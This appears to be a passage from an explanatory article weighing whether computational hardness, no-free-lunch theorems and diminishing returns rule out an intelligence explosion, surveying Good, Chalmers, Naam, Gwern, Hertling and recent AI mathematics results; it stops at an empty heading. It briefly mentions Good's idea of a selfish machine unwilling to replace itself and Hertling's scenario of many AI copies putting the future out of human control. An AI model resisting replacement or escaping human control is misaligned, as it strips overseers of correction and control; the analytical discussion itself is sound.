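# Do computational hardness, no-free-lunch theorems and diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion?

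## What is an intelligence explosion, and what must an argument against it show?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven improvement of AI makes further improvement come faster and faster. Building AI is intellectual work, so a machine good enough at intellectual work could take over building its successor, which could then do the same work better. Some philosophers and AI researchers take the possibility seriously and think it would be among the most important events in history. Others argue that it cannot happen because certain problems stay hard for any machine, no single method is good at everything, each further gain is harder to achieve than the last, and an intelligent system can achieve only what its surroundings allow.

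The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the idea its classic form in a paper that later writers date to 1965 or 1966. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. The argument then runs like this:

1. Suppose that people build one ultraintelligent machine.
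2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. One of those better machines takes over the design work, produces something better again, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Most of the later dispute concerns step 4. The philosopher David Chalmers, who is sympathetic to the argument, rebuilt it premise by premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He found that it depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He listed several ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, the gains might shrink from one generation to the next, or more intelligent systems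 might not be better designers. He also pointed out that the thesis need not hold forever. If a hundred steps are enough to get from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it, the thesis has to hold only for those hundred steps.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the work of producing more capable AI systems, either by changing themselves or by building successors. Good (1962) considered both routes. He remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one, but that its owners could get round this by letting the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger.

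Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, uses the term just as broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He includes cases in which humans still do almost all of the work, cases in which AI does everything, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Other writers are stricter. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 recent papers and separated bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from an open-ended kind, in which the system also changes the standard or the mechanism by which it improves. Nearly all of the papers were about the bounded kind.

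On the broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while choosing which research problems matter remained a bottleneck. Since AI already helps to build AI, a sceptic has to address how much that help yields and whether it is enough to speed up the next round of improvement.

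Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the intelligence explosion thesis, called this quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sketched three outcomes. In a "fizzle", the reinvested gains die away. In a "combustion", AI joins the world economy and growth gradually shifts to a higher rate. He uses "explosion" only for the third outcome, in which the returns are much larger. AI systems could be working on AI in any of the three.

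### Three claims under one name

Writers on both sides often call the whole subject "the singularity", a word borrowed from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. The word has done some harm, because it invites readers to treat separate claims as one. At least three are in play:

- Unlimited growth: the ability of machines eventually passes every finite level.
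- Acceleration: for some period, progress in AI makes further progress come faster and faster.
- A far-above-human endpoint: the process carries machines far beyond human ability, even if it then slows or stops.

A toy model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, which both Chalmers and Ord discuss, helps distinguish them. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of research, and that machines as able as human engineers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machine researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years in this model.

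Physics forbids that, as Chalmers readily grants. So add a physical limit to the model and let the doublings stop for good after the tenth. Unlimited growth is now false. Yet the ten doublings still take just under four years, each of them half as long as the one before, so progress accelerates all the way to the limit. And the machines finish 1,024 times as fast as they started, which is fast enough to do a year of research in under nine hours. One sound objection has removed the infinity and left the other two claims where they were. (The model is crude in other ways. It assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, for instance, and Ord notes that real chip-making has needed more and more labour.)

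Hardly anyone defends the idea of literally infinite growth. Ord, who models the fastest forms of growth in detail, is not sure that anyone in the field believes in it. He expects something more like an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, possibly many orders of magnitude above where it began. In his January 2018 blog post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and a sceptic, argued only that the growth rate of machine intelligence will not literally become infinite. He left the question of what might happen instead to his next post.

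Growth can also accelerate without leading anywhere very remarkable. The philosopher David Thorstad, another sceptic, gives the example of world population in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960 it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that proponents of an intelligence explosion must show that growth will last while intelligence increases by many orders of magnitude, as well as that it is rapid today. This is a fair demand on anyone who claims that intelligence will end up far above the human level.

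"Acceleration" can mean exponential growth, in which a quantity adds more at every step but its doubling time stays the same, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. Thorstad points out that such growth may be quite slow, since at 2% a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even with a doubling every two years, it takes twenty years. Most writers on the intelligence explosion therefore mean something stronger, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

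Proponents disagree about how long an intelligence explosion would take. Thorstad quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a "fast" takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, whereas the steps in Chalmers's argument may take decades. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that no amount of intelligence removes the time that physical experiments take. This is a serious objection to a takeoff that lasts days and depends on new physical technology, but it has much less force against one that lasts ten years. Luuk also accepts that trial and error can run far faster in purely digital fields.

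### Diminishing and logarithmic returns

Sceptics most often argue that improvement gets harder as it goes on. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of resources yields less improvement than the one before. Logarithmic returns are a severe case in which each equal step of improvement takes a constant multiple of the resources the last one took, so a linear gain needs exponentially growing resources. The table shows the resources needed for successive equal steps under three assumptions, in arbitrary units.

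| Step | Constant returns | Mildly diminishing returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 10,000 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 11,111 |

A tenth step would take 10 units in the middle column and a billion in the right-hand column. Under logarithmic returns, a laboratory whose budget grew tenfold every year would advance by only one step a year.

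Felten made this the core of his second post, published the next day on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. (A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%.) The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper reports the same pattern for Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Felten reasoned that if designing better machines is like playing better chess, a large rise in the designer's intelligence produces only a small rise in its design output, and machine intelligence grows barely faster than linearly.

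That would refute the acceleration claim in any interesting sense. It would not by itself set a ceiling, since a line that keeps rising eventually passes any given height, but the time it takes could matter a great deal.

Whether diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Chalmers imagines a 10% gain in intelligence that yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, these gains compound to only about 21% above the starting level. If each gain is instead 99% of the one before, so that 10% leads to 9.9% and then to about 9.8%, returns still diminish at every step, but intelligence approaches roughly 17,000 times its starting level. Growth equations specify how quickly returns must diminish to prevent an explosion, and economists have tried to measure whether returns to real research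 diminish that quickly.

Good's argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers notes that if it works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. A straight line on a chart may therefore reflect the choice of scale as much as the machine's abilities. Elo ratings can at least be interpreted in terms of games won, but there is no agreed equivalent for the ability to design AI.

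### The sceptics and their arguments

Felten and Thorstad are academics who set out to answer Good's argument directly. Many of the best-known objections come from people with other occupations, mostly outside research on AI risk:

- François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used programming library for neural networks.
- Ramez Naam is a computer scientist and former Microsoft engineer who also writes science fiction.
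- Nathan Myhrvold trained as a physicist and became Microsoft's first chief technology officer.
- Kevin Kelly is a journalist and was the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine.
- Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist and essayist.
- Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks.
- Keith Adams is a software engineer.

To refute Good's word "unquestionably", a critic need only describe one plausible way the loop could fail. Felten's comparison with chess does this, although he says that nobody can know for sure whether machine design resembles chess. Thorstad argues that the claim is extraordinary and that its defenders have not produced evidence to match, but he does not call an explosion physically impossible. Ruling out an intelligence explosion is much harder, because the critic must show that the obstacle exists and that it takes effect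 early enough to matter.

The objections fall into four families, and the same test applies to each of them: which of the three claims does it reach?

Arguments from computational hardness start with NP-hard problems. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a method that solves all its instances quickly. If greater intelligence cannot make such problems easy, even a very advanced machine will be unable to do some things, which counts against unlimited growth. The argument counts against AI far surpassing humans only if this limit is close to current human ability, and against accelerating progress only if improving an AI system is itself NP-hard.

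According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. Critics infer that no machine can be better than humans across the board. If they are right, an intelligence explosion could not produce such a machine, but systems might still be able to keep building more capable successors. Chalmers argues that an explosion does not require general intelligence. A single ability, such as programming, would be enough, provided that systems with more of it can build systems with still more of it, and that other abilities worth caring about rise along with it.

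Arguments from diminishing returns are mainly arguments against acceleration. They also count against the endpoint if returns shrink as fast as in Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, so whether they rule it out depends more on the rate at which returns shrink than on principle.

The remaining family of arguments rests on the idea that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and new information from the world, as Chollet argued in a widely read 2017 essay. On this view, a machine that improves only its own software soon runs short of something it cannot make for itself. That could slow self-improvement or cap it at a low level, depending on how quickly the machine's surroundings can also change and how much of what AI research needs already exists inside a data centre.

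## Do hard computational problems put a ceiling on what a machine can do?

For many practical problems, every known method needs a number of steps that grows extremely fast as the problem gets bigger, so a slightly bigger problem can be beyond any computer that people could build. Some sceptics conclude that a machine much more intelligent than a human would face the same limit and achieve only a little more than humans do.

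### How running time grows

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, usually written n. Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second. The table shows how long it needs if the number of steps grows as the square or cube of n, or doubles each time n goes up by one.

| Size (n) | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
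|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 27 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 70 | 4.9 microseconds | 343 microseconds | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A faster computer helps very little in the last column. In the same time, a machine a thousand times as fast can solve a problem about 32 times as large when the steps grow as n², and ten times as large when they grow as n³. When the steps grow as 2ⁿ, the largest problem it can solve rises only from n = 100 to n = 110.

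P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that even in the worst case the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The usual example is the travelling-salesman problem of deciding whether some round trip visits every city on a list without exceeding a distance budget. Checking a proposed route only requires adding up its legs. Finding one is much harder, since twenty cities allow about 60 million billion round trips.

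A polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would also give one for every problem in NP. The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, and so is 3-SAT, in which a computer must set yes/no variables to satisfy a long list of conditions, each of which is met if at least one of its three alternatives holds. The P versus NP question is whether polynomial-time methods for such problems exist. It was still open in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026), but nearly all specialists believe that no such methods exist (P ≠ NP).

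### From hard problems to weak machines

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructed the sceptics' reasoning in order to refute it. Gwern takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, and filled in steps that the sceptics had left unstated:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to difficult classes such as the NP-hard problems. Examples include planning, proving theorems, playing Go and training neural networks.
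2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals do.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent makes little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.
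8. So the arrival of intelligent machines makes little difference.

Gwern grants that the argument is valid, and attacks the premises.

Nathan Myhrvold, the former Microsoft technology chief, reached a related conclusion in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or even impossible for computers. He wrote that each increase in computing power and each clever algorithm had opened another class of problems to machines, "but only with human help", so people working at the boundary need not fear running out of work, at least for now. He thought the same of intelligence in general, which he described as a huge collection of tasks of very different complexity. He still expects machines to reach the human level. Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025) reports that at an event that March, he said he thought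 AI would get there after at least one more "miracle", and perhaps three to five.

Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, makes the argument in more technical terms in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He opposes what he calls "strong AI safety", the view that superintelligent AI threatens human survival. He says that computer scientists can prove theorems about hardness but not about "intelligence", which has no agreed definition. Theorems about hardness concern the problem itself, so they apply to every possible solver. Adams infers that any superintelligence would face hard problems just as people do, and he suggests that engineers use these problems to build barriers for AI, as cryptographers do against codebreakers. He admits that he has no formal method for turning cryptography into AI safety.

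A limit on every possible solver also limits people. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who says that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computers and plausibly human brains too, so we can't use it to tell how the two differ. Aaronson adds that to defeat humanity, machines wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time, but would only need better imperfect shortcuts than the ones evolution gave us. So the ceiling could be real and still be far above both people and machines, and complexity theory doesn't show that people are already close to it.

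### Typical cases and good-enough answers

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving all its instances would give fast methods for every problem in NP. The instances people meet in practice may still be easy to solve.

In March 2003 the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. A program that tried a billion routes a second would need almost ten million years to check every route through just 25 places. Yet by May 2004, according to Eurasia Review, researchers had proved that no shorter route existed, using about 85 years of single-processor computing time. They ruled out enormous numbers of routes without examining each one. Gwern cites a later instance with 85,900 cities that researchers also solved exactly.

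The same is true of 3-SAT. Programmers routinely use 3-SAT-style solvers in computer security and in checking software. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planning program solved a problem with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds. Rintanen called this an extreme case, and it doesn't show that every problem of that size is easy. But a method that tried every combination would be hopeless even at 100 variables.

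Practical users can also accept an answer that is slightly worse than the best. By June 2003, eleven months before the Swedish proof was complete, the researchers knew that no route could beat Helsgaun's by more than 69 units out of 855,597, or less than a hundredth of one percent. The remaining months of computing did not change the route. In Gwern's larger example, a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, researchers had found a route by 2007 that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one, or less than 5 kilometres in 10,000.

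Approximation also has limits. The Max-Cut problem is to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best known fast method guarantees about 88% of the optimum. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, and similar limits hold for a large family of optimisation problems. OpenAI published a claimed proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was "pretty sure" that it was a proof, although apparently no human had yet understood it. If the proof holds up, nobody can answer the hardness argument by saying that a close approximation is always available. But these are also worst-case limits, and a method that guarantees only 88% may do much better on real networks.

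Protein folding is an example of a task that is hard in theory. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the number of conceivable shapes grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Ramez Naam used protein folding to illustrate the exponential difficulty he expected in designing minds. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) listed protein folding and encryption among the fields that would change if fast algorithms existed for all the hard problems in NP.

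No such algorithms arrived, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It learned from structures that biologists had already worked out, instead of searching through every possible fold or simulating the physics atom by atom. Natural proteins are also far from the worst case, since cells fold them quickly and reliably. AlphaFold is less dependable for proteins with few known relatives, so it has made only part of the general problem easy, but that part is large and covers most of what biologists want.

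### Speed, hardware and small advantages

Complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two programs whose running times grow in the same way can differ a thousandfold in speed because one has better code or runs on specialised chips. Gwern argues that such differences let one agent tackle much larger problems than another, and that a powerful agent can also acquire more computers.

The table above shows that these replies work well when running time grows as n² or n³. They achieve very little against a method that really takes 2ⁿ steps, because a million times as much hardware adds only about 20 to n.

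Finding a better algorithm helps far more. If an algorithm takes 1.1ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ, the number of steps still grows exponentially, but a problem of size 100 takes about 14,000 steps instead of more than 10³⁰. The same computing power can then solve problems about seven times as large. A more intelligent researcher could make this sort of discovery.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that in the worst case, solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least cⁿ steps for some constant c greater than 1. For decades, most theorists expected that better algorithms could lower c but never bring it all the way to 1. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had found proofs that the hypothesis is false. If the proofs are correct, there is an algorithm that takes fewer than cⁿ steps for every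 c greater than 1, once n is large enough. P versus NP remains open, because the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

A central hardness conjecture may have been refuted, but this has not made any real problem easier so far. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, an article for the website Auton AI News, reports that Anthropic's algorithm overtakes brute force only above 10^10,000 variables, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. This should make one equally wary of the reverse inference, from a theorem about how running time grows to a claim about which real problems a machine can solve.

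Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large consequences. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a major advantage over its rivals by removing the last one or two percent of waste from its routes. Small advantages can also build up over a long series of decisions. An agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step completes a 100-step plan about 37% of the time, while one with a 0.1% chance succeeds about 90% of the time. This reply is convincing for competitive markets and long plans, but less so where luck dominates or rivals can quickly copy whatever works.

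Perhaps the weakest claim in the list is that all AIs combined would matter little if each one matters little. A program as able as a skilled person could run in millions of copies. Together they would do an enormous amount of work, including AI research, even if none of them ever solved a problem too hard for a human.

### Mathematics as a test of Myhrvold's claim

Myhrvold chose mathematics as his example, and it's a good test of his argument because if computational hardness protected human work anywhere, it should do so there. Gwern lists theorem proving among the tasks in the difficult complexity classes, and no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof.

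AI results on test problems have improved very quickly. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and had then solved the last one that no AI had managed. The two scores are not exactly comparable because the set changed, but Epoch declared the tier saturated.

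Test problems have answers that somebody already knows. In 2026 OpenAI also claimed results on famous open problems, and outside experts have checked them to very different degrees:

- **The unit distance conjecture (May).** An internal model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in geometry. OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). One of them, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, had "no doubt" that the solution was a milestone.
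- **Navier–Stokes (8 September).** In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, with a Lean version. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues then found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen still thinks that the Lean code contains a correct solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports.
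- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis (26 October).** The Lean check confirms a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, though one that is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an outside review. They warned that their involvement should not count as certification, Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports.
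- **Yang–Mills existence (26 October).** This is the first half of a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of particle physics. A committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Its members checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they did not claim to understand the 1,147-page written proof fully. The second half, the mass gap, remains open.

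If Lean accepts a proof, a hidden logical error is very unlikely. People must still confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, and understanding why the proof works is a separate task.

The best-confirmed result comes from Anthropic. On 20 November its researcher Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old problem about prime numbers, written in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of proofs announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026). Alpöge had guided the work, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

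Myhrvold's phrase "only with human help" still fits this proof, since Alpöge guided the model and mathematicians had spent years writing the library the proof relies on. But the explanation has failed. Theorem proving is exactly as hard in the worst case as it was when Myhrvold wrote, yet machines have solved problems that had defeated people for generations, because doing so didn't require a method that finds every proof.

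A sceptic can fairly object that laboratories announce their successes, while nobody outside knows how many problems the models failed to solve. AI may be solving just the famous problems that happen to suit it. Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, accepts that this suspicion was reasonable for earlier results, but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named that problem in advance as a warning sign. He also expects the methods to work on anything with a definite test, including the improvement of AI. This expectation goes further than the evidence, because Lean can check a proof step by step and AI researchers have no comparable check for a new design.

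### What hardness does rule out

Hardness still sets real limits, and AI has recently helped to establish one. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers by adding up a very large set of products. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that, as the table grows, any method of calculating the permanent by addition and multiplication needs more steps than any polynomial allows. No machine, however intelligent, could get round that limit. The result does not prove P ≠ NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independent checking programs have accepted Anthropic's proof, but that no full review by human mathematicians is public yet.

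If P ≠ NP is also true, no machine will ever be able to solve every large travelling-salesman problem exactly in polynomial time. A machine may sometimes have the best possible route without being able to prove that it is the best, as Helsgaun did for fourteen months.

We shouldn't expect a superintelligence to break sound encryption just by thinking, either. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tested 10³⁰ of them every second would need more than 10³⁹ years. This limit rests on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a cipher is secure only if typical instances are hard as well as the worst ones. Much of what cryptographers rely on is conjecture, although Adams describes complexity theory as an incredibly strong mathematical edifice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also a conjecture that most theorists trusted, and it has apparently been refuted. NDTV's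 *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that this does not directly break existing encryption.

A barrier that relies on a hard problem works only if there is no way around it, so even an unbreakable cipher protects less than Adams's proposal suggests. Gwern points to the American National Security Agency, which has often exploited software bugs, intercepted computers in the post and stolen keys rather than attacking the mathematics.

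Defenders of the hardness argument can best reply that complexity theory is still evidence of difficulty, even where it proves nothing about a particular task. Researchers have looked for fast general methods for NP-hard problems for half a century, despite large commercial rewards for success, and have found none. Encryption shows that it is easy to create problems whose typical cases are hard, so there may be no helpful structure to exploit. Naam observes that computational chemistry is still difficult even though a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s. A reader of the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* also objected that errors can accumulate when a long plan depends on one approximation after another.

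This argument is reasonable, but its force depends on the task. It is close to decisive for breaking a good cipher and much weaker for engineering. The forum post's counterexample is engineering design, where the number of possible engines or processors also grows far too large to search by trial and error, yet human engineers design good ones. Gwern thinks that to derive a limit on AI from how much computation it needs, one must trace in much more detail how extra computing power improves performance on particular tasks and what that improvement is worth in the world.

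## Is designing a more intelligent machine itself too hard a problem?

An AI could be far better than people at most tasks and still fail to improve itself quickly if each better design is much harder to find than the last. This version of the hardness argument bears directly on an intelligence explosion, which depends on AI designing better AI. Sceptics have made the argument informally, with a simple growth model, and formally, with a proof about machine learning.

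### Naam's model of self-improvement

In two 2014 guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, Ramez Naam argued informally against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI becomes almost godlike "in a blink". *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated copy of the first post, objects that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. For example, modeling a molecule exactly requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Chemists use approximations instead, but even the fastest and crudest of these take a number of steps that grows as the square of the problem's size. Naam suspected that designing minds scales at least as badly.

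The second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, turned this suspicion into numbers, using a spreadsheet that a reader named Paul Baumbart had built. The rules are simple:

- "Intelligence" means the ability to do AI research. The whole team that builds the first AI has level 1.
- A mind of level 1 can build a mind of level 2.
- The difficulty of building a mind of level L is L², or some other function of L.
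- A mind with twice the intelligence can do twice as much design work in one generation.

Designing a mind of level 2 has difficulty 2² = 4, so the human team can evidently do 4 units of design work. The level-2 AI can do 8 units, which is enough to design a mind of level √8, or 2.83. That mind can do 11.3 units, enough to build a mind of level 3.36. In general, a mind of level L builds a successor of level 2√L, so the levels approach 4 but never reach it. The table shows the same calculation for other assumptions about difficulty.

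| Generation | Difficulty L | Difficulty L^1.1 | Difficulty L² | Difficulty L³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 4 | 3.76 | 2.83 | 2.52 |
| Third AI | 8 | 6.66 | 3.36 | 2.72 |
| Fourth AI | 16 | 11.2 | 3.67 | 2.79 |
| Ceiling | none | 2,048 | 4 | 2.83 |

Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so. The model supports that, but how close to linear the growth is matters a lot. With an exponent of 1.1, there is still a ceiling, but the 25th AI would be about a thousand times as good at AI research as the team that started the process.

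The original version of Naam's first post contained an error. It said that if designing intelligence is an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself". On Naam's own assumptions, the successor would be √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent as the AI, a step from 2 to 2.83. Dividing by √2 instead gives 0.7. Gwern also points out that the AI could at least copy itself, and so "design" a successor exactly as intelligent as itself. In Naam's corrected post, the successor is 40% more intelligent than the first AI, the next is 19% more intelligent than that one, and the process levels off at double the first AI's level, which is the table's sequence from 2 to 4.

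In the corrected version of the claim, self-improvement works every time but yields less each time, rather than failing at once as it does in the first version.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The model gives every generation the same computing power and the same amount of time. Gwern's main reply is that nothing holds either of them fixed. The same curve also means that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, and the obvious response to that is to get more computers. Naam acknowledged part of this, writing that the chart leaves out hardware progress made by others but counts the benefit of any hardware the AI designs for itself. The chart doesn't allow for an AI, or a company that owns one, buying more machines.

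Suppose that computing power doubles with each generation and that design work rises in proportion. If difficulty is still L², the levels are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Intelligence doubles every generation and no longer has a ceiling. This is steady exponential growth if the generations are equally long, and an intelligence explosion if they get shorter.

If the computers instead stay fixed and each generation takes as long as it needs, the generations must last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time for intelligence to keep doubling. Again there is no ceiling, but intelligence rises in a straight line, taking 15 units of time to reach level 16 and about 1,000 to reach level 1,000.

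The model's result also depends on a less obvious assumption, that each mind designs its successor from scratch, as if it had inherited nothing from the research that produced it. Real researchers start from the existing design. If going from level 1 to level 2 requires only the difference between 4 and 1, and each later mind likewise does only the work needed for the improvement, the levels run 1, 2, 3.16, 4.41, 5.72, 7.06, with gains that settle at about 1.5 per generation. The computing power and the time per generation are the same here as in Naam's model.

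So the ceiling of 4 is an artefact of the set-up, but the slowness is more robust. If difficulty grows as the square of the level and the stock of computers never changes, progress doesn't accelerate under any of these variations. Naam's argument against a takeoff in days, on whatever hardware the first AI runs on, holds up reasonably well. His argument against acceleration in general depends on how fast computing power grows and on the exponent, for which he had no measurement, only an analogy with chemistry.

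Gwern also objects that no defender of an intelligence explosion ever said it required "escape velocity", which Naam said his AI would not reach. Gwern uses the number of neurons in animal brains to show how much can change even when returns diminish, though this is more an illustration than a measurement. A fly has about 250,000, a house mouse 71 million, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. The mouse has 284 times as many neurons as the fly, and the cat about eleven times as many as the mouse, but nobody would say their intelligence differs by as much. Returns to extra neurons therefore seem to diminish all the way up, yet the last step, from animals like cats and monkeys to people, has transformed the planet.

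Naam also cited Intel as evidence. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran the software for designing the next ones. This loop helped to keep computing power doubling at a roughly constant rate, so it's a fair example of a feedback loop that doesn't explode. But Intel's engineers did not become more intelligent with each new chip, and AI that does their work would close that gap.

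Naam also used this example to argue that the first AI to surpass a single human would still be no match for the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work went into it. The science fiction novelist William Hertling agreed, and he also rejected a hard takeoff. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, added an obstacle that Naam had left out, the time needed for testing. He imagined an AI that fills 10,000 computers and wants to try 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours of training and two hours of tests, partly to check that nothing else has got worse. With no spare computers, the AI has to run the trials one after another, which takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years.

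The generation time, the length of one turn of the self-improvement loop, may therefore depend more on experiments than on thinking. Hertling's figure depends on his assumption that the AI has to test every idea at full size. If it could use versions a hundredth as large, it could run a hundred trials at once and finish in five days. Developers try out ideas on small models first for this reason, though the results don't always hold at full scale.

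Hertling still thought that Naam was too relaxed about what comes afterwards. At the rate computing was then getting cheaper, an AI that filled 10,000 computers would need only 100 ten years later and one after twenty. Anyone could then run it, or the original owners could run 10,000 copies. He compared this with chess, which perhaps a few thousand people play at a very high level, while millions of machines can run a program that beats all of them. Hertling thought a population of such AIs, arriving over twenty years, would be enough to put the future out of human control, even without an intelligence explosion.

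### A proof that human-like AI cannot be learned

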